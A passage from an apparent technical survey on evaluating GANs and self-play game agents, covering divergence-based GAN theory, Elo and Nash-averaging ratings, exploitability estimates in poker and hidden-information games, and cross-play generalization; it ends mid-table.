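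Huang and Zhang (2022), in *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge*, defend the divergence view in a different way. They describe an ideal process in which every generated point $y$ moves with velocity

$$\frac{\nabla D^*(y)}{2(1 - D^*(y))},$$

where $D^*$ is the optimal discriminator for the current distribution. Points move towards regions that the discriminator rates as more realistic. Huang and Zhang prove that the JSD never rises during this process and that the generated distribution converges to the data. The proof assumes that the data's probability density is positive everywhere, which rules out both the parallel lines and the circling example.

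Other researchers had modified GANs to follow flows of this kind. Huang and Zhang prove that the original algorithm, with the original loss, already simulates their own flow. Each generator update is equivalent to moving a batch of generated points a short way along the flow, then taking one gradient step on the generator to reduce the squared distance between each generated point and its new position.

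That hidden fitting step can make the generator depart from the flow. Suppose the flow would move two points from 0 and 10 to 10 and 20, but the fit gets only halfway. The generator then produces 5 and 15, which match neither new position. Huang and Zhang argue that such errors can keep a GAN from ever reaching the data. They suggest fitting the new points as a set instead of pairing each one with its predecessor, but leave this to future work. Under the equivalence, then, GAN training descends a divergence only while the discriminator stays optimal and the fit stays accurate.

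### Convergence with penalties

Mescheder and colleagues extended the analysis of gradient penalties from a two-parameter model to general networks. They proved that penalizing the discriminator's slope at either real samples ($R_1$) or generated samples ($R_2$) makes training converge if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough. The proof requires that some setting of the generator reproduces the data exactly.

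Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, prove a similar local result for R3GAN, a GAN whose relativistic loss compares the score of each generated sample with that of a real one. They cite earlier work showing that this loss has no local minima in which the generator ignores part of the data, and that a path along which the loss never rises leads to the best generator. Gradient descent won't necessarily follow that path, and Huang and colleagues prove that without a penalty, training doesn't always converge.

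Huang and colleagues tested the theory on StackedMNIST, a dataset of images that each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common combinations. With only the $R_1$ penalty, training soon diverged under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss. The local theorem covers this case, but only near equilibrium, and they point out that a new generator is very unlikely to start close enough. With both penalties, training was stable. The ordinary loss produced 693 of the 1,000 combinations, with a KL divergence of 0.927 from the true distribution. The relativistic loss produced all 1,000, with a divergence of 0.078.

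These divergences compare only how often each combination appears, so they don't measure how realistic the digits look. They also show that stable training doesn't guarantee an accurate generator. A generator that produced 693 combinations equally often would have a divergence of about 0.37, so the one trained with the ordinary loss must also have produced its combinations very unevenly, even though its training was stable.

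R3GAN also did well on photographs of faces. By a standard measure, the distance between its generated images and real ones was 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an older design of similar size. This distance was not part of the training objective.

### Three claims about divergences

A divergence is lowest at equilibrium in the game that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, where the discriminator can be any function and the generator can match the data. With a limited discriminator, only the weaker kind of divergence is guaranteed to be at its minimum at equilibrium, and the generator may differ from the data in ways that no available discriminator detects.

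The claim that every training step lowers a divergence is false in general. The circling example disproves it for all divergences, and the claim remains false even when a mild penalty makes training converge. It does hold for idealized training, where the distributions overlap, the steps are small and the discriminator is always optimal. Ordinary training may come close to these conditions for long stretches, but the parallel-lines example shows that a GAN can also succeed where the divergences proposed for it give the generator no direction to move in.

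Whether a trained generator is at the minimum of a divergence depends on the run. Local convergence theorems show that it can stay there once it gets near, but not that it will get near. On StackedMNIST, R3GAN came close to the minimum by one measure, while the ordinary loss with the same penalties settled well short of it. We can find out only by comparing the generator's samples with the data, because neither the loss nor the fact that training has settled is enough to establish that the generator is at the minimum.

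## How can progress be measured when the opponents keep changing?

Unlike a GAN's generator, a game-playing policy has no fixed target for comparison, so we can measure it only against other players. The win rate against the current opponent is the easiest result to record during self-play, but it cannot show progress when the opponent is an identical copy, because symmetry fixes it at one half (counting a draw as half a win). The rate is the same for a chess program that gets stronger every day, the learner that goes round the disc, and the player in the numbers game whose total falls from 3 to 0.

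If the opponent is a separate learner, the win rate can change, but it doesn't show which side has changed. A predator that catches its prey more often may have become faster, or the prey may have become slower. A steady win rate is just as ambiguous. Simione and Nolfi (2019) quote a list of possible outcomes of an evolutionary contest, including one where both sides settle at a mutual local optimum and another where they cycle forever. Either could produce a steady win rate of 50%.

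### Better against whom?

*The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) points out that calling one agent better than another requires a set of opponents and a criterion for combining the results against them, such as the average. A match between the two agents isn't enough. Suppose agent A beats everyone except Z, and Z loses to everyone except A. Z would win a match between them, but few people would call Z the better agent.

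Keeping the criterion fixed and changing the set of opponents gives three kinds of progress:

- Local progress means that new agents do better than their predecessors against the current opponents.
- Historical progress means that they do better against all the opponents met so far in the run.
- Global progress means that they do better against all possible opponents.

Selection directly produces only local progress. Testing candidates against an archive of past opponents can turn this into historical progress, but no archive can enforce global progress, because it would have to contain opponents that nobody has met. Miconi notes that MaxSolve guarantees only historical progress. The algorithm may discard a candidate that would have passed more of the tests it hasn't yet discovered.

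Historical and global progress can conflict. Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, describes experiments in which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predators and prey against each other. In one version, each generation faced only the current opposing champion. In the other, it also faced an archive of earlier champions. Agents evolved with the archive were significantly better at beating their own ancestors, but in some conditions they lost to agents evolved without it. One explanation is that each new champion makes up a smaller share of a growing archive, so the opposition gradually stops changing and offers less variety. Miconi compares mistaking historical progress for global progress to using the training set as a test set.

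### Reading a table of checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a policy from some point in training. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed playing each generation's champion against the opposing champions of all earlier generations and plotting the results as a triangle of dots. A master tournament also plays each champion against later opponents, which completes the square. The same idea works for self-play. Here is an invented example with five checkpoints, showing the percentage of games that the row's checkpoint wins:

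| Checkpoint | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 | vs agents from another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 15 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 40 | 65 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 55 |
| 5 | 85 | 75 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 35 |

In a table of win rates between checkpoints, the diagonal is each checkpoint's win rate against itself, which is always 50%. Each checkpoint beats the one before it 70% of the time, so there is local progress at every step.

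We look for historical progress by comparing neighbouring rows over the opponents met so far. Against checkpoints 1 to 3, checkpoint 3 averages 67% and checkpoint 4 only 58%, mainly because checkpoint 4 no longer beats checkpoint 1. Checkpoint 5 recovers, averaging 78% against checkpoints 1 to 4, compared with 56% for checkpoint 4.

Checkpoint 5 has the best record within its own run but the worst against agents from elsewhere, as the last column shows. We couldn't have predicted this from the other five columns. Even the last column covers only a sample of opponents, so it can cast doubt on global progress but can't establish it.

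In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon applied such tables to simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, which competed for control of a cube. Two populations evolved for 500 generations, so a full table would have required 250,000 matches. Sampling about one champion in ten reduced this to 2,500. In one run, the champions of one population had very similar records from about generation 120 onwards, which suggested that the population had settled into one type of creature and later changes were only fine-tuning. Miconi and Channon could also see where a champion lost to an opponent that its ancestor had beaten. But they warn that a table from a single run gives no information about superiority in general, and they recommend also matching champions from different runs against each other.

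The dominance tournament, a method that takes less computation, records a new champion only if it beats all the champions already on the list. For the invented run, the list would contain checkpoints 1, 2, 3 and 5. It leaves out checkpoint 4, which loses to checkpoint 1, but does not show that checkpoint 5 is weak against opponents from outside the run.

### Elo ratings

A table with hundreds of checkpoints is hard to read, so researchers usually reduce each agent's results to one number. On the usual chess scale, the Elo model from earlier predicts that player $i$, with rating $r_i$, beats player $j$ with probability

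$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

After each game, the player's rating changes according to the difference between the result and the prediction:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \eta\,(S_{ij} - \hat p_{ij}),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $\eta$ is typically 16 or 32. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. If $\eta$ is 32, a player rated 1600 who meets one rated 1400 has a predicted win probability of 76%, and therefore gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss.

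*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that if everyone plays everyone equally often, Elo ratings stop drifting when each player's total wins match the total that the ratings predict. The predictions for individual pairings can still be badly wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, each of the three players wins half its games, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even game in every pairing, although every result is certain.

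Something similar happened with real Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues examined two versions of AlphaGo, one using only its value network (which estimates who is winning) and the other only its policy network (which proposes moves), along with an older program called Zen:

| Result | Actual frequency | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
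| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Multidimensional Elo gives each player two extra numbers, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and adds $c_{i1}c_{j2} - c_{i2}c_{j1}$ to the rating difference before converting the total to a probability. This extra term is the payoff from the disc game, so the model can represent a cycle. Its closer fit shows that Elo's errors came from assuming a single strength and not from noise, although a model with three numbers per player would be expected to fit better.

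### The effect of the schedule

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that Elo has exactly one set of ratings at which no player's rating is expected to change, provided that the win probabilities and the frequency of each pairing stay fixed and that a chain of matches connects every player to every other. These ratings exist even when the results don't fit a single scale, but they then depend on who plays whom.

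Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 75% of the time. A win rate of 75% corresponds to a lead of 191 points, so different schedules give these ratings:

| Pairings played | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A–B and B–C | 191 | 0 | −191 |
| Only B–C and C–A | −191 | 191 | 0 |
| Only C–A and A–B | 0 | −191 | 191 |

Any of the three can rank first. Under the second schedule, Elo predicts that A would beat C in 90% of their games, but A would actually lose 75% of them.

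If each checkpoint in a self-play run plays only its predecessor, ratings can rise without any overall improvement. In the disc game with steps of 10 degrees, each new agent has an average payoff of 0.17 against the last one. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, that is a 59% win rate, worth 61 rating points. After a full lap of 36 steps, the rating has risen by about 2,200 points, but the agent is identical to the one that started. If the 36 agents all played one another equally often, they would have the same rating.

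Many competitions also pair players whose current ratings are close, so the schedule changes with the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ratings may never converge under this kind of pairing, and their own result helps explain why.

### Adding a duplicate

The make-up of the pool has a similar effect. In rock-paper-scissors with a second scissors player, the payoffs are:

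| Player | vs rock | vs paper | vs scissors | vs second scissors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a second scissors player to rock-paper-scissors creates a ranking among strategies that were level before. If everyone plays everyone equally often, rock's Elo rating ends up about 92 points above the scissors players' and 183 above paper's. Those ratings imply that rock will beat paper 74% of the time, although rock always loses to paper.

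A policy that changes slowly during training leaves behind many near-identical checkpoints. An agent's Elo rating then depends heavily on whether it happens to beat the style of play those checkpoints share. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this could mislead population-based training that uses Elo to decide which agents to copy.

A rating method is clone-invariant if an exact copy of an agent gets the same rating as the original and doesn't change any other agent's rating. Simple averages and Elo fail this test. So does multidimensional Elo, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023).

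### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to solve this problem. It uses a game in which two people each choose a mixture of agents from the pool, then draw one agent each and have them play a match. The payoff is the log-odds of winning the match, so an even match is worth 0 and a 99% chance of winning is worth 4.6. Nash averaging finds an equilibrium of this game and scores every agent by its average payoff against the equilibrium mixture. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible.

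In rock-paper-scissors with one player of each kind, the equilibrium weights are 1/3 each. If a second scissors player is added, the two scissors players can share the scissors weight of 1/3 in any proportion, and maximizing entropy splits it equally. The weights are then 1/3 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 1/6 for each scissors player. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, rock's weighted average score is −1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0. The other players also average 0, as every player did before the copy was added.

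If the pool fits a single scale, Nash averaging gives all the weight to the agent with the highest rating, or to several if they tie, so it measures how well each agent does against the best. The runner-up gets no weight, even if it loses to the leader only 51% of the time, so results against the runner-up don't count.

The scores also depend on which agents are in the pool. Without paper, rock would get all the weight and scissors would have a negative score, but with paper included, all three score 0. Nash averages therefore can't show progress if the pool grows during training. Every agent with positive weight scores exactly 0 and no agent can score higher, so the best agent scores 0 at both the start and end of training, whatever it has learned. To compare old and new checkpoints, we would have to rate them together in one fixed pool.

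Small changes in the results can also have large effects. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, converted here to win rates, agent 1 wins 82% of its games against agent 2, and agent 2 wins 82% of its games against agent 3. If agent 3 wins 50.5% of its games against agent 1, all three score 0. If agent 1 wins 50.5% of those games instead, it gets all the weight and agent 2's score falls to −1.51, although agent 2's results have barely changed. This sensitivity could matter in practice because clone invariance is guaranteed only for exact copies, and successive checkpoints are near-copies.

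Nash averaging can also rate agents that perform tasks instead of playing one another, by treating the choice of tasks as an opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games and found that human players tied with the best programs. They suggest that the programs had looked better than humans on average because too many of the games suited the programs. This explanation may be right, but the tie is weak evidence of equal ability, because the method gives the same score to every agent with positive weight in the equilibrium.

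### Alpha-rank and deviation ratings

Alpha-rank models a population that moves from one strategy to another over time. It rates each strategy by the share of time the population spends on it in the long run, rather than scoring agents against an equilibrium. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with ratings based on payoffs.

In a simplified version, the population considers one other strategy at random at each step and switches if that strategy beats the current one. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, it spends a third of its time on each strategy. If a second copy of scissors is added, the population is twice as likely to leave paper as any other strategy, because two of the three alternatives beat paper and only one beats each of the others. It then spends 40% of its time on rock, 20% on paper and 20% on each copy of scissors. This version can handle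 cycles, but adding a duplicate still changes the ranking.

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. Other games can have many separate equilibria, which may give different ratings, and finding a suitable one can be intractable. Marris and colleagues avoid this with a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution over everyone's choices. No player can gain on average by ignoring it and always playing one fixed strategy. A strategy's deviation rating is the average change in payoff from switching to it:

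$$r_p(a'_p) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G_p(a'_p, a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the joint distribution, $G_p$ is player $p$'s payoff, $a$ lists everyone's choices, and $a_{-p}$ lists the other players' choices. At equilibrium no rating is above 0.

Several distributions may qualify, so the method chooses one that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible. It then fixes the ratings of the strategies with that gain and repeats the process for the rest. An exact copy of a strategy has the same gain as the original, so adding it doesn't change the maximum. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy is rated 0 with or without the second scissors player.

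Marris and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which language models compete to answer users' prompts. They argue that it is a three-player game in which the players are two models and a prompt. Anyone can submit many similar prompts that suit a particular model. If the prompts were equivalent, this would raise the model's Elo rating but not its deviation rating. The case for deviation ratings rests on proofs of such properties, because there is no general numerical test of whether a rating is good. Like the other methods, they cover only strategies in the pool.

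### How the methods compare in practice

In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly different methods find the right ranking of agents that perform many tasks. The agents don't play one another. In each round, the method receives two agents' scores on one task, and Elo counts the higher score as a win.

In the artificial data there were 8 agents and 50 tasks, and each task ranked the agents according to a noisy version of one true ranking. The real data came from 8 agents on 57 Atari games. The table shows the average error over 10,000 rounds in identifying and ordering the top three agents, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible:

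| Method | Artificial, similar tasks | Artificial, varied tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of scores | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization treats each comparison as a vote and adjusts the ratings to reduce the number of votes that the ranking contradicts. (The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after every sample, while the other figures for the last three methods come from versions that refit all the data.)

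Lanctot and colleagues conclude that Elo is a reliable choice in practice despite its known theoretical failures. They attribute Nash averaging's poor results to its equilibrium favouring tasks on which agents score badly, because the rankings on those tasks may be far from the true ranking.

The comparison suits Elo, however, because the artificial data contain one true ranking by design. For Atari, Lanctot and colleagues had no true ranking, so they used the ranking that disagreed least with the 57 games. Soft Condorcet Optimization had an advantage there because it minimizes a smoothed version of the same disagreement. The results are good evidence that Elo recovers a ranking when one exists, but they don't show whether any single ranking could describe a pool of self-play agents that beat one another in cycles.

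### What a rising rating means

A rising rating shows that an agent's results have improved within a particular pool of opponents and schedule of matches. It is stronger evidence of general improvement if the pool is fixed and includes agents from other training runs, and if every agent plays every other agent.

It doesn't show that the agent has a single underlying strength, because Elo assigns ratings even to players in a cycle. To find out whether one number per agent is enough, we can look at the original results. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo can reproduce a set of win probabilities exactly only if, for every three agents,

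$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} + \log\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} + \log\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}} = 0,$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B. For the three agents that each beat the next 75% of the time, the sum is 3.3. Real win rates are noisy and will never give exactly zero, so a more practical test is to fit the ratings to some pairings and see how well they predict the others, as Brown and Young did with their agents' choices between objects.

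Even ratings that pass this test measure only how often an agent wins. Two capture-the-flag agents could have the same rating even if one is trying to win and the other is trying only to tag opponents and capture flags.

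## What does exploitability measure, and what does it leave out?

Exploitability measures how much the most damaging opponent the rules allow, called the best response, can win from a policy beyond what equilibrium play would concede. Unlike a rating, it therefore doesn't depend on which opponents are in the pool.

In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play concedes nothing, so a policy's exploitability is simply what its best response earns. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

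| Opponent always plays | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Paper | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Scissors | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

An opponent that mixes its moves earns a weighted average of the last column, so it can't do better than always playing paper. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.3. If the player chooses each move with equal probability, every entry in the last column is 0, so its exploitability is 0. A player that always makes the same move has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

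Many games favour one seat, such as the player who moves first. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore let the best response play half its games in each seat. If $u_1(a, b)$ and $u_2(a, b)$ are the payoffs to the first and second player when $a$ moves first and $b$ second, then

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \tfrac12\Big[\max_o u_1(o, \pi) + \max_o u_2(\pi, o)\Big].$$

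This is half the total that Savcı measured. One of their games is a small version of the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's stones. The first player can always win. Against a perfect policy, the best response earns 1 when it moves first and −1 when it moves second. These cancel, so the perfect policy has zero exploitability even though it loses half its games.

### Exact calculation

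With the policy frozen, a program can find the best response to it by working backwards from the end of the game. Hidden information complicates this, because the best response can't depend on cards its player can't see. It has to choose one action for each information state, meaning everything the player has observed so far. For each information state, the program lists the hidden situations that fit, weights them by how likely the frozen policy is to have acted as observed in each, and picks the action with the best average result before moving back one decision.

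The calculation has to cover the whole game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes this as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, has about $10^{160}$, too many for anyone to calculate exploitability.

### Estimates from an imperfect exploiter

The average winnings of any opponent that follows the rules give a lower bound on exploitability, because no opponent can win more on average than the best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used this fact to test poker programs. Their exploiter, called local best response, has access to the program's strategy. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold and updates these probabilities after every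 action the program takes. It then calculates its expected winnings for each bet it could make, assuming that either the program folds immediately or nobody bets again. It chooses the most profitable action and folds if none is profitable.

Lisý and Bowling measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced opening bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 per hand. Local best response won at least 3,180 per hand from each of four competition programs, including the second and third best in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The top three programs had beaten one another by less than 24 per hand.

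The estimate varied greatly with the exploiter's options. Against one of the four programs, local best response won 574 per hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes throughout, but 4,675 when it could only call in the first two rounds of betting. Local best response looks only one action ahead, so with every size available it had bet too much too early. A fifth program represented the cards in full detail but only a few bet sizes. When restricted to those sizes, local best response lost 536 per hand, although a true best response under the same restriction would have won 90. Local best response won 2,403 when it could choose from 56 sizes in the last two rounds.

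Timbers and colleagues proposed training a fresh opponent against the frozen policy, as Savcı later did, which doesn't require knowledge of poker. Their exploiters combine a neural network with search. In two small games, these agents won between 86% and 97% of what an exact best response would win. In a simplified form of hold'em, the method found 69% of the exploitability of a player that always calls, compared with 99% for local best response. Against a player that acts at random, the trained agent found 99% and local best response found 65%.

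A trained exploiter may miss an agent's weaknesses because its network is too small, its training is too brief, or it never wins a game from which it could learn. Timbers and colleagues suspect this last problem in chess, where their exploiter beat a program that had trained for 50,000 steps but not one that had trained for 100,000. The later program may have been sound, or its weaknesses may have been too hard to find by chance.

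Sampling error can also push an estimate above the true value. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured how much each player lost to whichever of 43 opponents beat it by the most. Uniform play appeared to lose 9.31 points over 1,000 rounds, though its true exploitability is zero. They attribute this partly to taking the maximum of many noisy results, which tends to select the luckiest opponent.

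Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used self-play to train an agent called Solly at Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hands. They then trained exploiters against frozen copies of Solly. In the three-player game, the exploiters won about 1.0 unit per round from an early copy and about 0.25 from later ones. An exploiter with layers four times as large did no better, so the low score is probably not due to network size, though another training method might have produced a stronger exploiter.

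With three players, even an exact equilibrium gives a player no worst-case guarantee, because two opponents can help each other. Dewey and colleagues saw signs of this when Solly played two copies of OpenAI's o3 language model. Each copy's bids closely reflected its hand. The copy that bid second won 15 units per 100 rounds, while the first lost 12 and Solly lost 3. The exploiter test couldn't have revealed this weakness, because it pitted one learner against two copies of Solly.

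### How exploitable is ordinary self-play?

Many researchers have believed that cycling makes ordinary self-play unsuitable for games with hidden information. Most alternatives build on methods with convergence proofs, such as fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimization, which tracks regret separately at every information state. Researchers usually compared these methods in tiny games, such as Leduc poker with its 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in under two minutes for five much larger games:

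| Game | Information states | Equilibrium payoff to first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 27.3 million | 0.38 |

In the phantom and dark games, players can't see their opponent's moves. A player who tries to use an occupied cell must choose another, except in the abrupt versions, where the player loses the turn.

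Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), phasic policy gradient and magnetic mirror descent are generic policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network to make actions with better results more likely. The other four were neural fictitious self-play, policy-space response oracles, R-NaD, and ESCHER, which is based on counterfactual regret minimization. For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, making 5,250 runs. They then ran the best five combinations ten more times each with new random seeds, for another 1,750 runs, so that the final results wouldn't merely reflect lucky tuning runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

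The generic methods performed roughly equally, and none of the other four algorithms outperformed them. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched or came close to them in some games but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and policy-space response oracles did poorly in most, although some of their runs found an exact equilibrium in Dark Hex. Direct matches between the trained policies gave similar results.

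The generic methods were still some way from equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues estimated that their version of magnetic mirror descent had an exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, while a conventional solver that stores a separate strategy for every information state got below 0.001. But methods with convergence proofs can also converge slowly. In Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, fictitious play without neural networks still had an exploitability of 0.29 after 512 iterations.

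### Why the policies may not have cycled

All three generic methods train a policy against its current self and keep the last network, as plain self-play does. They also penalize large changes to the policy and add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting less predictably.

In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to the 0.5/0.3/0.2 player is to play paper every time, which has an exploitability of 1. If we add the policy's entropy to its payoff as a bonus, with a weight of 1, the best response becomes 29% rock, 44% paper and 27% scissors. Its exploitability is 0.14, less than half the original player's. The best response to this new policy, with the same bonus, has an exploitability of 0.06, and further responses get ever closer to uniform play. A weaker bonus can have the same effect if each update changes the policy only slightly. The bonus pulls the policy towards uniform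 play, so it has the same drawback as any fixed reference policy when equilibrium play isn't uniform.

Rudolph and colleagues found the lowest average exploitability with entropy weights between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Earlier comparisons may therefore have run PPO with too little regularization. The results undermine the inference from proofs that unregularized learners cycle to the claim that the policy-gradient methods people actually use do too. They are compatible with the proofs themselves, and they don't show that self-play converges without an entropy bonus.

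Rudolph and colleagues say they haven't established their hypothesis that generic methods are as good as or better than the alternatives. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only one algorithm from each of the three older families, which have dozens of variants. The settings they tried may not have suited every algorithm, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps. They also tuned methods they expected to lose, though they published all the runs. I also think the comparison may have been unfair, because the generic methods' starting value for the entropy bonus came from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent, which had used two of the same games.

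### Equilibrium play against weak opponents

Even if training produces a policy with zero exploitability, that policy may not take advantage of an opponent that anybody could beat. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, uniform random play earns 0 on average against an opponent that always plays rock, while paper would earn 1.

Equilibrium policies profit from some mistakes in games more complex than rock-paper-scissors. Every move does equally well on average against a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses uniformly at random, but a poker player can lose money to an equilibrium policy by folding excellent hands. Timbers and colleagues tested a near-equilibrium policy against a weak learned agent. The near-equilibrium policy won 87% of the possible reward in Liar's Dice but only 30% in Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, policies with low exploitability tend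 to win reliably in practice.

Lanctot and colleagues studied the tension between safety and profit in a game of 1,000 consecutive rounds of rock-paper-scissors, where players can look for patterns in their opponents' moves. The 43 opponents were programs from two competitions held around 2000, some of them deliberately weak:

| Player | Average winnings over 1,000 rounds | Largest average loss to any of the 43 |
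|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| Iocainebot | 255.00 | 5.00 |
| Uniform play | 0.00 | 9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 |

Greenberg and Iocainebot won the two competitions. Both predict the opponent's next move in many ways, allow for the opponent predicting them too, and use whichever strategy would have worked best so far. Greenberg beats weak players by wide margins and loses almost nothing to strong ones, so against this population it looks better than uniform play in every respect.

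Greenberg's true exploitability can't be zero, however. To win on average, it must sometimes favour one move over another. An opponent that knew its program could play at random, which loses nothing on average, until Greenberg favoured a move, and then choose the reply that beats it. A policy with zero exploitability in this game must therefore average exactly zero against every opponent. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that neither average winnings nor exploitability is generally sufficient by itself, and they propose ranking players by average winnings minus exploitability.

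In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) report the same tension in programs that a language model wrote and improved through evolution. One evolved component uses the opponent's actions to guess its hidden cards. Adding this component raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. Li and colleagues explain that a worst-case opponent can act deceptively to make such guesses wrong.

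Learning about an opponent can help a policy win, but here it worsens the policy's exploitability score. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a policy pursues winning, at least if winning includes taking advantage of weak opponents.

### High exploitability from a single weakness

A high exploitability score is also weak evidence that a policy lacks the goal. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player that loses to one clever line of play with a player that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, because the best response can play the clever line every time. Exploitability depends on how often an opponent can force a weakness to appear, even if ordinary opponents may almost never find it.

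In poker, too, folding every hand is much less exploitable by Lisý and Bowling's measure than playing like one of the best programs of 2016, even though it would lose to almost anyone. Act1, the least exploitable of the competition programs they tested, had lost its match against Slumbot, which finished second that year.

Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs. This would distinguish the strong chess player from the one that resigns, which any opponent can beat without training. It still wouldn't explain why the strong player loses. That player may be pursuing a win but misjudging one type of position, or it may have learned many good responses but none for that type of position.

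Exploitability also depends on how much computation the policy can use. When Timbers and colleagues let their Go program search more before each move, the exploiter took much longer to learn how to beat it. Li and colleagues found that exploitability changed with the number of simulated games their programs ran per decision. One evolved search method with 100 simulations was less exploitable in Leduc poker than a standard method with 1,000. Strictly speaking, a network that gets more time to search is a different policy, with its own exploitability. But if we attribute a goal to the network, we would hardly say that the goal changes with search time.

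### The worst case

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy with an exact exploitability of 0.02 loses at most 0.02 per game on average to any opponent, including opponents unlike any it met in training. The average is taken over equal numbers of games in each seat. This limit holds as long as the policy stays fixed and its opponent can't see its random choices in advance.

An estimate from a trained exploiter doesn't support the same prediction, because a better exploiter might win far more.

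## Do trained agents win in general or only against the opponents they met?

Exploitability covers every possible opponent but measures only the worst case. If winning in general means doing well on average, we have to test a policy on a sample of opponents it didn't train with.

### Partners and strangers

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two policies together in each of several runs that differed only in their random seed. They then paired each policy with its own partner and with policies from the other runs, and averaged the two players' total reward over 100 episodes. They call the resulting table a joint-policy correlation matrix. The proportion of reward lost when policies from different runs play together measures how far the policies have overfitted to their partners.

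In one of their games, laser tag, each agent sees only part of a grid world. An agent scores a point by hitting the other agent twice with a light beam, and the agent it hits loses no points. In two other games, the agents collect apples or walk to their destinations.

| Game | Reward with partner | Reward with stranger | Loss | Loss after training against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
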